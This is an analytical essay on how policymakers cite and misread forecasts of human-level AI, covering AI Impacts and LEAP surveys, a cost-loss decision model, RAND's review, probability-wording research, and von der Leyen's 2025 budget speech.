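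The argument for acting early depends mostly on whether waiting would do more harm than acting too soon, and RAND's review gives a case on each side. Even if AI doesn't transform the world until 2050, the testing capacity, trained staff and monitoring that governments built in the 2020s will still have been useful. But premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research, a loss that can't be measured because the research never happens. The argument can also justify almost any amount of safety spending, because a large enough catastrophe outweighs any cost.

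### The argument for waiting

The argument for caution starts from the same surveys:

1. Human-level AI is probably decades away.
2. Experts disagree widely about when it will come.
3. Present harms need the same money and attention, or better evidence will arrive before a decision is due.
4. So governments should deal with present harms first, or wait.

The survey median supports the claim that human-level AI is decades away, and the spread of answers supports the claim that experts disagree. These claims are awkward to use together because, for a given median, wider uncertainty makes early arrival more likely. If every researcher were sure that HLMI would arrive between 2045 and 2049, the median would be about 2047 and the chance of arrival by 2027 would be zero. The 2023 respondents had the same median but a 10% chance by 2027, because their forecasts were so spread out. Wider uncertainty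 is therefore a reason to prepare. It also makes very late arrival more likely, which is a reason to choose preparations that a government can easily reverse.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for human-level AI was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, when the median date was 2047. The expected wait shrank by 21 years while only seven passed. Some people distrust the dates because they seem to recede, and Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. The 2023 median is close to that figure, but the series as a whole doesn't fit the pattern. The distrust will be more reasonable if the next survey again gives about 24 years.

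Waiting for evidence makes sense when the evidence will arrive in time and could change the decision. The surveys are poor evidence to wait for, because their medians have not settled since 2013. Tests of existing systems are more informative, but they may give only a short warning.

The 2023 survey gives some support to putting present harms first. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. However, the question didn't separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be. The survey also can't show that governments would take money for one problem from the budget for another.

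The surveyed researchers did not clearly side with either argument. In 2023, 70% of them wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. AI Impacts also asked about Stuart Russell's worry that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of those who answered called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

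### A worked example

Weather forecasters have a simple method for decisions of this kind, the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to 1922. Someone has to decide whether to protect against an event such as ice on a road. Protection costs C, and ice on an unprotected road causes a loss L. If the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Protection therefore pays when:

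C < p × L, which is the same as L / C > 1 / p

Suppose that in January 2024 a government was considering a policy that would take effect at once and avert a loss only if HLMI arrived by 2027. The 2023 survey gives a 10% chance of that, so the policy would be worth its cost if the loss were more than ten times as large. A policy that cost $1 billion would have to avert a loss of more than $10 billion.

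The median does not appear in this calculation. To see how little it matters, compare the survey's forecast with two invented ones:

| Forecast | Chance of HLMI by 2027 | Median | Acting pays if L / C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | 10% | 2047 | 10 |
| Same early chance, later median | 10% | 2100 | 10 |
| Same median, less uncertainty | 1% | 2047 | 100 |

The case for this policy depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives early, so cutting that chance to 1% makes the policy ten times harder to justify. Moving the median back by 53 years without changing that chance does not weaken the case, so an official who opposes the policy because the median is decades away has not given a reason against it.

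The median matters more for policies that take a long time to prepare. If preparation takes K years, starting in 2024 rather than 2029 makes a difference only if HLMI arrives between 2024 + K and 2029 + K. If it arrives earlier, both starts are too late, and if it arrives later, both are in time.

The survey's forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or by two percentage points a year if it rises steadily. A five-year delay then carries a 10% chance of suffering the loss, for any preparation time between 3 and 18 years. If the median were 2087 instead, the forecast would rise by only two-thirds of a point a year, and the chance would fall to about 3%. The cost to weigh against this risk is the extra cost of starting five years sooner, which is less than C because the government would eventually pay for the preparation either way.

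Both calculations assume that early arrival without the policy would certainly cause the loss, and that the policy would certainly prevent it. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of arrival by 2027 gives 0.5%, so L would have to be more than 200 times C. If the policy had only a 50% chance of working, L would have to be more than 400 times C. The 5% is a rough guide, because respondents were thinking about HLMI whenever it arrives, and early arrival may be more dangerous.

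Almost any policy meets even a ratio of 400 if L is the loss of humanity. RAND pointed out this problem with the urgency argument. When the loss is that large, a 0.1% chance of early arrival would justify the policy nearly as well as a 10% chance, so the survey makes no difference.

The survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is uncertain, because respondents gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance only by 2037. If the true chance of HLMI by 2027 was 3%, the original policy was justified only if L was more than 33 times C. If the chance was 20%, L needed to be only more than 5 times C. A policy with a ratio of 1,000 is justified at either probability, and one with a ratio of 2 at neither. The survey matters most when the ratio is between about 5 and 33, because the decision then depends on whether the survey is right.

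The comparison with weather has limits. A road authority makes the same decision every winter, so its mistakes average out, and forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days. HLMI will arrive at most once, and nobody has been able to check the probabilities that surveyed researchers give for it.

People who act on a 10% chance will also usually find that the feared event doesn't happen, and they may then ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the model through a compliance rate q, the probability that people act on a warning. The average gain from a warning is then q × (pL − C). If false alarms reduce compliance from 100% to 50%, they halve the average gain from every later warning.

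Timeline surveys have already produced dates that could look like false alarms. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their milestone a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 AI Impacts respondents gave theirs a 10% chance by about 2025. Both years passed without human-level AI. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. But an official who had cited one of those years in a speech would have had to explain why human-level AI had not arrived.

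The same will probably happen with 2027, and it won't remove the case for acting. If HLMI has not arrived by then, the steady rise implies that 8 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall in the following four years, a chance of about 9%. A policy covering those years would be worthwhile if L were more than about eleven times C. These figures still rest on opinions from autumn 2023, so an official deciding now should look for a newer forecast.

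### What a complete citation would include

An official who wants readers to be able to check such reasoning has to give them more than a single forecast year. A complete citation would state how the survey worded the milestone, when it ran, who answered and the response rate. It would also give at least two points on the forecast distribution, how far respondents differed and how much the answers changed with how the question was asked.

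The 2040 date that the White House used depends on whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed. They contacted 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies (31%). Attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI sent 72 of those replies, a response rate of 65%. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. Its median was 2040, the same as the overall figure. The 100 most-cited AI authors sent only 29 replies, with a median of 2050. If the White House had quoted that group's median, the date would have been 34 years away instead of 24.

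An average can hide disagreement even in a larger sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Müller and Bostrom let their respondents answer "never". When asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, 28 of them did, about one in six, and the published median of 2075 excludes them.

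A complete citation of the 2023 survey needs only about a hundred words:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six AI venues, 15% of those it contacted. The 1,714 who answered about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave, on average, a 10% chance that this would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered about machines doing every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. On the task question, the 50% date was about 17 years later when respondents were asked for probabilities than when they were asked for years. A reanalysis combining the task and occupation questions found that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

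The table scores four texts that quote a survey date. "Partly" means a text mentions the point without giving the survey's own definition or figure.

| Text | Milestone wording | Year of survey | Sample and response rate | More than one percentile | Spread of answers | Framing effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House council, 2016 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| British department, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
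| British science office, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| RAND, 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Of the four sources in the table, the British department gave only the date by which human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving. The other three gave only median dates, so their readers could not work out whether a policy to guard against early arrival was worth its cost. The International AI Safety Report is not in the table because it cites the survey without giving a forecast date.

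### A borrowed definition in RAND's review

RAND gets only "partly" for the milestone because at one point its review gives the wrong definition of HLMI for the survey it cites. In its third chapter, under the limitations of expert surveys, the review compares the AI Impacts answers on FAOL with those on HLMI, which it describes as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". It cites the 2023 survey, but the wording is Müller and Bostrom's.

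The context rules out a deliberate change of definition. The summary of the review correctly describes HLMI in the surveys as machines outperforming humans at every task. The second chapter correctly attributes the other wording to Müller and Bostrom, but calls it common in expert surveys. The confusion is understandable because the two milestones share a name, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its question as much like Müller and Bostrom's, with a refined definition. Language models drafted most of RAND's text, and RAND's researchers say they had to correct drafts that conflated distinct concepts, but they don't say whether a model or a person wrote this sentence.

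The refined definition is much harder to meet. It covers every task rather than most professions, requires AI to outperform a typical human rather than match one, and adds a condition about cost. A reader of RAND's third chapter would think that researchers expect AI to match typical workers in most jobs by 2047. The researchers gave that date for the harder milestone and would presumably have given an earlier one for the easier milestone, so RAND's slip makes their forecasts look more cautious than they were. The difference in years is unknown because AI Impacts didn't ask the same people both questions.

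The slip also weakens RAND's point. RAND cited the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL as an example of a framing effect, but the gap is puzzling only under the survey's actual wording. If the comparison is between most professions and all occupations, a gap is unsurprising because the last few occupations could take decades.

The summary also wrongly states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which makes the gap look even less strange. Researchers were asked only about feasibility. An official who relied on the summary might conclude that researchers expect capable machines in 2047 and then a 69-year delay before employers use them, a forecast that does not appear in the survey.

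The two definitions cause more problems in RAND's appendix, which describes Müller and Bostrom's result of roughly mid-century, then 2061, then 2047, as a consistent shift towards earlier dates, although the second date is later than the first. Müller and Bostrom's date is also for the easier milestone, so it can't be the start of a trend. The shift from 2060 to 2047 still holds because AI Impacts asked the same question both times. RAND's broader conclusions don't depend on the claimed trend, because RAND advises against planning around a single year.

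### How readers interpret statements of probability

A correct citation can still mislead if readers misunderstand the probabilities. Psychologists have studied this mainly using reports from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

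Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability phrases as the IPCC defines them. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase, one group the official range and the other a narrower one.

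In the groups whose sentences had no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the IPCC's range. Adding numbers reduced this to 41%. Access to the table helped only slightly, which is a bad sign for official texts that put their definitions in an annex. The errors were mostly towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them.

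The White House science office also used the phrase "very unlikely" in 2016, to describe the chance of general AI within 20 years. If its readers were like these volunteers, about half of them took the phrase to mean a chance of one in three or more. They may have understood it better than the volunteers did, because some of the climate sentences were confusing. One sentence, for example, called it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

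The same pattern appeared outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than its writers intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, showing people the numbers raised the share who understood the phrases as the IPCC did from 27% to 40%, so most still misread them.

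Readers also notice how precise a number is. When Budescu and colleagues put a range five percentage points wide beside "very likely", volunteers' own ranges for the phrase were about 11 points wide, compared with 23 points when the official range was shown. A reader who sees only the date 2047 may therefore assume that researchers agree much more closely than they do, though the experiment didn't test dates.

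Budescu and colleagues also advise writers to define an event precisely before giving its probability. Volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level, though other differences between the sentences could explain this. "Human-level AI" is at least as vague as an extreme night, so two officials who agree on a 10% chance may have different events in mind.

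Wording can favour one policy argument even when readers agree on the number. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents completed a sentence that said either that an event was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" gave a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

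The phrase also affected how much people thought scientists agreed with each other. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought a scientist using it was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In a further experiment, with 802 people, a range of 10–33% had much the same effect as "a small probability". It drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, and people thought more scientists agreed with it.

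An official could therefore describe the 2023 survey by writing that HLMI is unlikely by 2027, or that there is a small chance of it by then. Both are accurate, but the first will make readers think of reasons to wait and the second of reasons to prepare. Writing "10%" probably has an effect closer to the second. But the effect on policy may be modest, since the wording made no detectable difference to how worried people were in the experiment with 802 participants.

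## Surveys compared with company insiders and forecasters

Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive range from 2047 in one survey to about 2033 on a forecasting platform and "one to two years" from the head of an AI company. Very few official texts compare such dates. The British science office did so briefly in 2023, and the fullest comparison since then is RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Its advice is mainly for the US executive branch, Congress and the national security community, but it isn't a government text. RAND started the work on its own initiative and funded it from its own income and donations.

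### The dates side by side

RAND compares the survey median of 2047 with central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and compute-based models. It adds that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years.

A compute-based model estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and projects when developers will have that much. In 2020 the best-known model, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median date of about 2050. Analysts who have since put newer data into such models get about 2030. Inputs such as chips and dollars are measurable, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in assumptions can move the date by decades.

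| Source | Milestone | When they forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus | Platform's own criteria, easier than many definitions | Early 2026 | About 2033 |
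| Compute-based models | Varies by model | Various | 2030s |
| Some company leaders | AGI or "powerful AI", loosely defined | Early 2026 | One to four years away |

Some of the gap comes from differences in the milestones. A forecasting platform has to name an event that anyone can verify, and RAND thinks this leads to narrower targets and therefore earlier dates. The AI Impacts milestone also includes physical work, so it differs greatly from what most company leaders describe.

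It is tempting to put the rest of the gap down to the age of the AI Impacts survey, but LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026 and their date is later still. It is later than it looks, too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, they put the chance of its happening by 2050 at 50%. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance:

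0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly, and the panel might take a while to agree that AGI had arrived, which would push the date later. Even so, well-informed people asked recently can still give a date in the 2050s, so an official can't dismiss late dates as outdated answers from 2023.

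RAND argues that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across several independent methods. For example, the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the survey median also moved earlier. But the methods seem less independent than RAND suggests, because forecasters can read the surveys and the compute models, and everyone hears what the companies say. RAND also cites an "independent European policy assessment" that put AGI plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND itself published that assessment, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, 2025), which reviewed the same evidence.

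RAND sorts experts by how they think AI will develop instead of averaging their dates. Some expect more computing power to be nearly enough, and predict AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others expect AGI to require new methods, which could take until the 2050s or longer. A third group doubts that AGI would change the economy quickly, whenever it comes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Averaging their dates would be a mistake because they are predicting different events.

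### RAND's advice and its account of neglect

RAND advises officials to use forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners do. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even when they disagree about how likely it is. They pick contingencies that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle. RAND wants government agencies to add AI scenarios to these contingencies, including some in which AGI arrives within a few years. In RAND's experience, plans made for a difficult future often work in an easier one too.

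Agencies would also decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. RAND's examples are an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The right evidence depends on the policy. Security measures should be based on what models can do, because a dangerous model can cause harm before many people use it. Retraining programmes can wait until effects on jobs are visible.

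RAND's advice is sensible, but as with the OECD's scenarios, officials still need probabilities to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario. RAND also concedes that if the company leaders are right, AI may advance too quickly for much of the preparation it recommends to be completed in time.

RAND says that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how their own choices would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower it to 10% or leave it at 20%. RAND proposes that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how the forecast date would change if governments cut investment or signed an agreement.

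Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive if science continued without major disruption. The survey's estimate of 2047 is therefore close to a forecast for a world in which nobody pauses AI development. A senator weighing a pause can't learn from it how long a pause would delay the technology.

RAND also thinks that agencies rarely combine forecasts with planning unless senior people direct them to. Better survey questions wouldn't fix that.

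### "Already next year"

The clearest case of a leader relying on company insiders is a speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave on 20 May 2025 about the European Union's next long-term budget. She said that during negotiations over the current budget, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it "already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

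The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what this was based on. The Commission replied about three months later. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reports that the reply cited professional knowledge and a review of scientific literature, and named Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The last three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

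On 10 November, AI scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to withdraw the statement. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported more than 70 signatories, and the number passed 200 within a few days. The letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), calls the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the signatories also asked her to diligently evaluate other marketing claims about AI.

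The scientists had a good point about the sources, though they overstated it. In their letter, they name the three executives as the basis for the speech and, in that passage, leave out Bengio, a university professor who chairs the international safety assessment. They also contrast the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast of human-level AI, including a survey median, comes with a formal proof.

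The reply is weak evidence of what von der Leyen's staff had read in May. It contained a link that pointed to ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot without disclosing it. Officials may have gathered the four names before the speech or looked for support only after somebody asked.

The two dates in von der Leyen's sentence probably come from different kinds of source. She gave no source for 2050, but it resembles the dates in Müller and Bostrom's old survey, while "next year" resembles what executives were saying. If so, part of the 24-year jump came from changing the source. She could have compared like with like by using the AI Impacts median, which moved from 2061, when negotiators were designing the current budget in 2019 and 2020, to 2047 by the time she spoke. That fourteen-year shift would have supported her argument almost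 as well without being open to dismissal as marketing.

She was arguing for a more flexible budget. She told the conference that 90% of the current budget is allocated from the start and that its flexible instruments are worth less than 4%. She gave AI as one example of why this is too rigid, then turned immediately to storms, floods and heatwaves. The budget would need to be flexible whether human-level AI were coming in 2026, in 2047 or at an unknown time, and perhaps most of all if the time were unknown.

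When the scientists objected, a Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI next year, only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson said responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios". This is close to RAND's advice, but it is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen already next year" unless approaching human reasoning is much easier than reaching it.

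Two of the critics have argued that such claims do damage. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also cite the Commission's chatbot, which cost about €7 million over three years, and nearly €200 million paid to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services. But the cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, before the speech, and a government would need cloud services whatever it believed about AGI. The plan's wording is better evidence that the companies' expectations have reached policy documents, though it doesn't establish that the Commission would have spent less without them.

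Von der Leyen's prediction has held up better than the letter's word "inaccurate" suggests. In 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. Her sentence was badly sourced, but it was closer to the truth about mathematics than a survey median of 2047 would have been. It was also easy to get right, because "approach human reasoning" is a vague phrase.

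### The State Department's outside report

The US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, to report on the national security risks of advanced AI. *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, which Gladstone published in 2024, drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI companies, and on those companies' public predictions that AGI could arrive by 2028.

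Interviews were a reasonable way to learn about security and morale inside the companies, which a survey of conference authors would not have revealed. They are less suited to predicting when human-level AI will arrive, for the same reasons that applied to the insiders' views Toner relayed to the Senate. The report also carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the department or the US government. A commissioned report shows what officials wanted to find out and can be quite influential, but the officials may not have accepted its conclusions.

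### What insiders, researchers and forecasters know

80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI. They can try models that nobody outside has used, and they know what their researchers plan to do next. This helps them a lot in forecasting the next year or two, but less in longer forecasts, because they can't yet try the models that will exist in, say, 2035.

RAND treats the companies' spending as an implicit forecast, noting that four of the largest were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. But a company may invest because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first, even if it doesn't believe AGI is close. The biggest investors also make some of the boldest claims, so their spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts.

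Insiders' predictions vary a good deal in accuracy. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. Amodei's predictions have come closer. In January 2026 he said that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, and AI progress since then has supported his prediction, at least in mathematics.

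Company leaders also seem more likely to give early dates than other people in the industry. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the panel's industry experts with its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, and found small and rarely significant differences between the groups. An official who hears an early date from a chief executive shouldn't assume that the wider industry shares it.

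The researchers AI Impacts surveyed are far more numerous, and they were not chosen for their enthusiasm about AGI. As a group, they have less to gain from a particular answer than a chief executive does. But their answers date from 2023 and change by decades depending on how the questions are worded. Judging by the length of such surveys, they also gave each question only a few minutes' thought. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their answers, but they still disagreed widely. Across the questions that allowed a range, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

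Unlike surveyed researchers and company insiders, forecasters have a record of past predictions that anyone can score. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. That tournament's questions were about world politics and resolved fairly soon, so skill at answering them may not carry over to a question about 2050. RAND cites a separate tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially.

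Few people bet on distant questions in real-money prediction markets because they would have to wait so long for the payout. RAND also warns that a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price to influence opinion.

### A Millennium Prize problem, years early

LEAP asks about events that people can check, and one of them has now happened. In 2025 it asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one. The panel's figure for 2027 was 10%. For 2040 the median expert gave 60%, while a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

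AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, ten months after LEAP's report came out. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. After 88 hours, the agents had proved that a solution can "blow up", meaning that an infinitesimally small part of the fluid starts to flow infinitely fast. They took another 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents built on a method that two Spanish mathematicians had developed, but LEAP's question would have counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution.

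A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof working with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

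The event came in 2026, which is consistent with the 60% forecast for 2040. The 10% forecast for 2027 is a more useful test, and the panel did badly on it. If an official had equally trusted two advisers, one who gave 10% and one who gave 50%, the official should trust the second five times as much after the proof, because the second gave the event five times the probability. One event can't show more than that. Superforecasters and the public had given much the same answers as the experts.

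Metaculus asked a stricter version of the question in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to solve the problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had made a forecast, so it deserves little weight as a crowd forecast. Precise criteria don't always make a platform's dates earlier, though RAND suggests they tend to. In this case, a journal could take years to referee a proof that a computer has already checked, and the forecasters may have allowed for that.

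### Eight hours of software work

A second test is the length of software task that AI can complete. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP participants when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

Starting from METR's figure of 1.5 hours on 20 April, the panel also forecast the figure for the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, which means doubling about every seven months, the same pace as in the previous six years. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings. Even if the figure reached eight hours on the first day of 2030, each of those doublings would take about 29 months. The typical expert seems to have expected progress to continue at its previous pace until the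 end of 2026 and then slow to about a quarter of that pace.

There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, but not one this soon. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts'. If the old pace continued from there, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The best models now often finish day-long tasks, though perhaps less than 80% of the time. The experts' forecast of 2030 now looks late, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 probably does too.

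AI has improved fastest in mathematics and software, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so models can be trained on whether they succeeded. Experts who underestimated progress there might still be right about nursing or plumbing. The results therefore count more against LEAP's date of 2050, which leaves out physical work, than against the AI Impacts median of 2047, which includes it. Both dates now look more likely to be too late than too early, though we can't tell from the evidence by how many years.

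For a decision that depends on the next two years, an official should probably give the most weight to insiders and recent test results, and ask forecasters to estimate the probability of specific events. Surveys are more useful for decisions that reach into the 2040s, because insiders mostly lose their advantage when predicting that far ahead, and the spread of opinion matters more than anyone's central estimate.

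### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's design also has difficulties, one of which led to an error in its first report. The panel read three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues wrote in their summary that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

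The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the one that had come true. The designers chose this wording because no official statistic will record which scenario came true, so the panel has to judge. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

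Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the chance that rapid progress is the best description in 2030. Suppose a share *a* of the panel would choose it if it were, and a share *b* would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share of votes is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *p* is 10%, *a* is 70% and *b* is 18%, the answer is about 23%. If *p* is 30%, *a* is 60% and *b* is 7%, it is also about 23%. An expert who gave rapid progress a 10% chance and one who gave it a 30% chance could therefore have given the same answer.

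After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report to describe the 23% as the expected share of panellists. Anyone who quotes "a 23% chance of rapid progress" is citing a probability the panel never gave. The error doesn't affect the LEAP forecasts in the International AI Safety Report, which are for test scores and electricity use.

LEAP can question the same people again, a more useful feature that the big surveys lack. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average expert rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster rating from 7.50 to 7.89. A different sample cannot explain this change. The White House's council hoped for this kind of regular measurement in 2016, when it spoke well of repeated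 surveys and forecasting tournaments.

### Evidence from inside a company

RAND considers AI speeding up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and notes that companies are best placed to measure it. A survey of conference authors can't measure it, because most of them don't know what happens inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Because an outside body assessed inside evidence, this avoids the usual choice between informed and independent sources.

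However, readers can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The estimate also covers only one company and one kind of task, so a government can't simply halve the time to 2047.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen worried that companies exaggerate, but an official who discounted Anthropic's statements as hype would have underestimated the acceleration even more.

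### From a citation to a decision

Direct research on what policymakers do with AI forecasts is scarce. The closest evidence in RAND's review comes from a series of 2024 wargames in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Their recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. So a date can change what people advise, at least when they believe it and have to act on it before the exercise ends.

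Officials' decisions seldom depend on the exact date in a forecast. Von der Leyen cited a startling date in a speech, but the policy she wanted was a budget with more room for unexpected events, which she also wanted because of floods. In 2016 the White House quoted a forecast of 2040 but based its advice on other grounds. Anyone counting citations would record both as cases of forecasts informing policy, though a different year would not have changed either recommendation. A minister may also read a forecast, or hear one privately from a chief executive, and change a budget without ever citing it.

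To bring forecasts closer to decisions, Negele proposes that the European Union commission a report on AGI and present it to the heads of government at a dedicated meeting. The report would be explicit about its uncertainty and ideally finished within six months. The leaders might still ignore it, but they would first have heard the evidence, and somebody at the meeting could ask them what they would do if AGI came in 2030.
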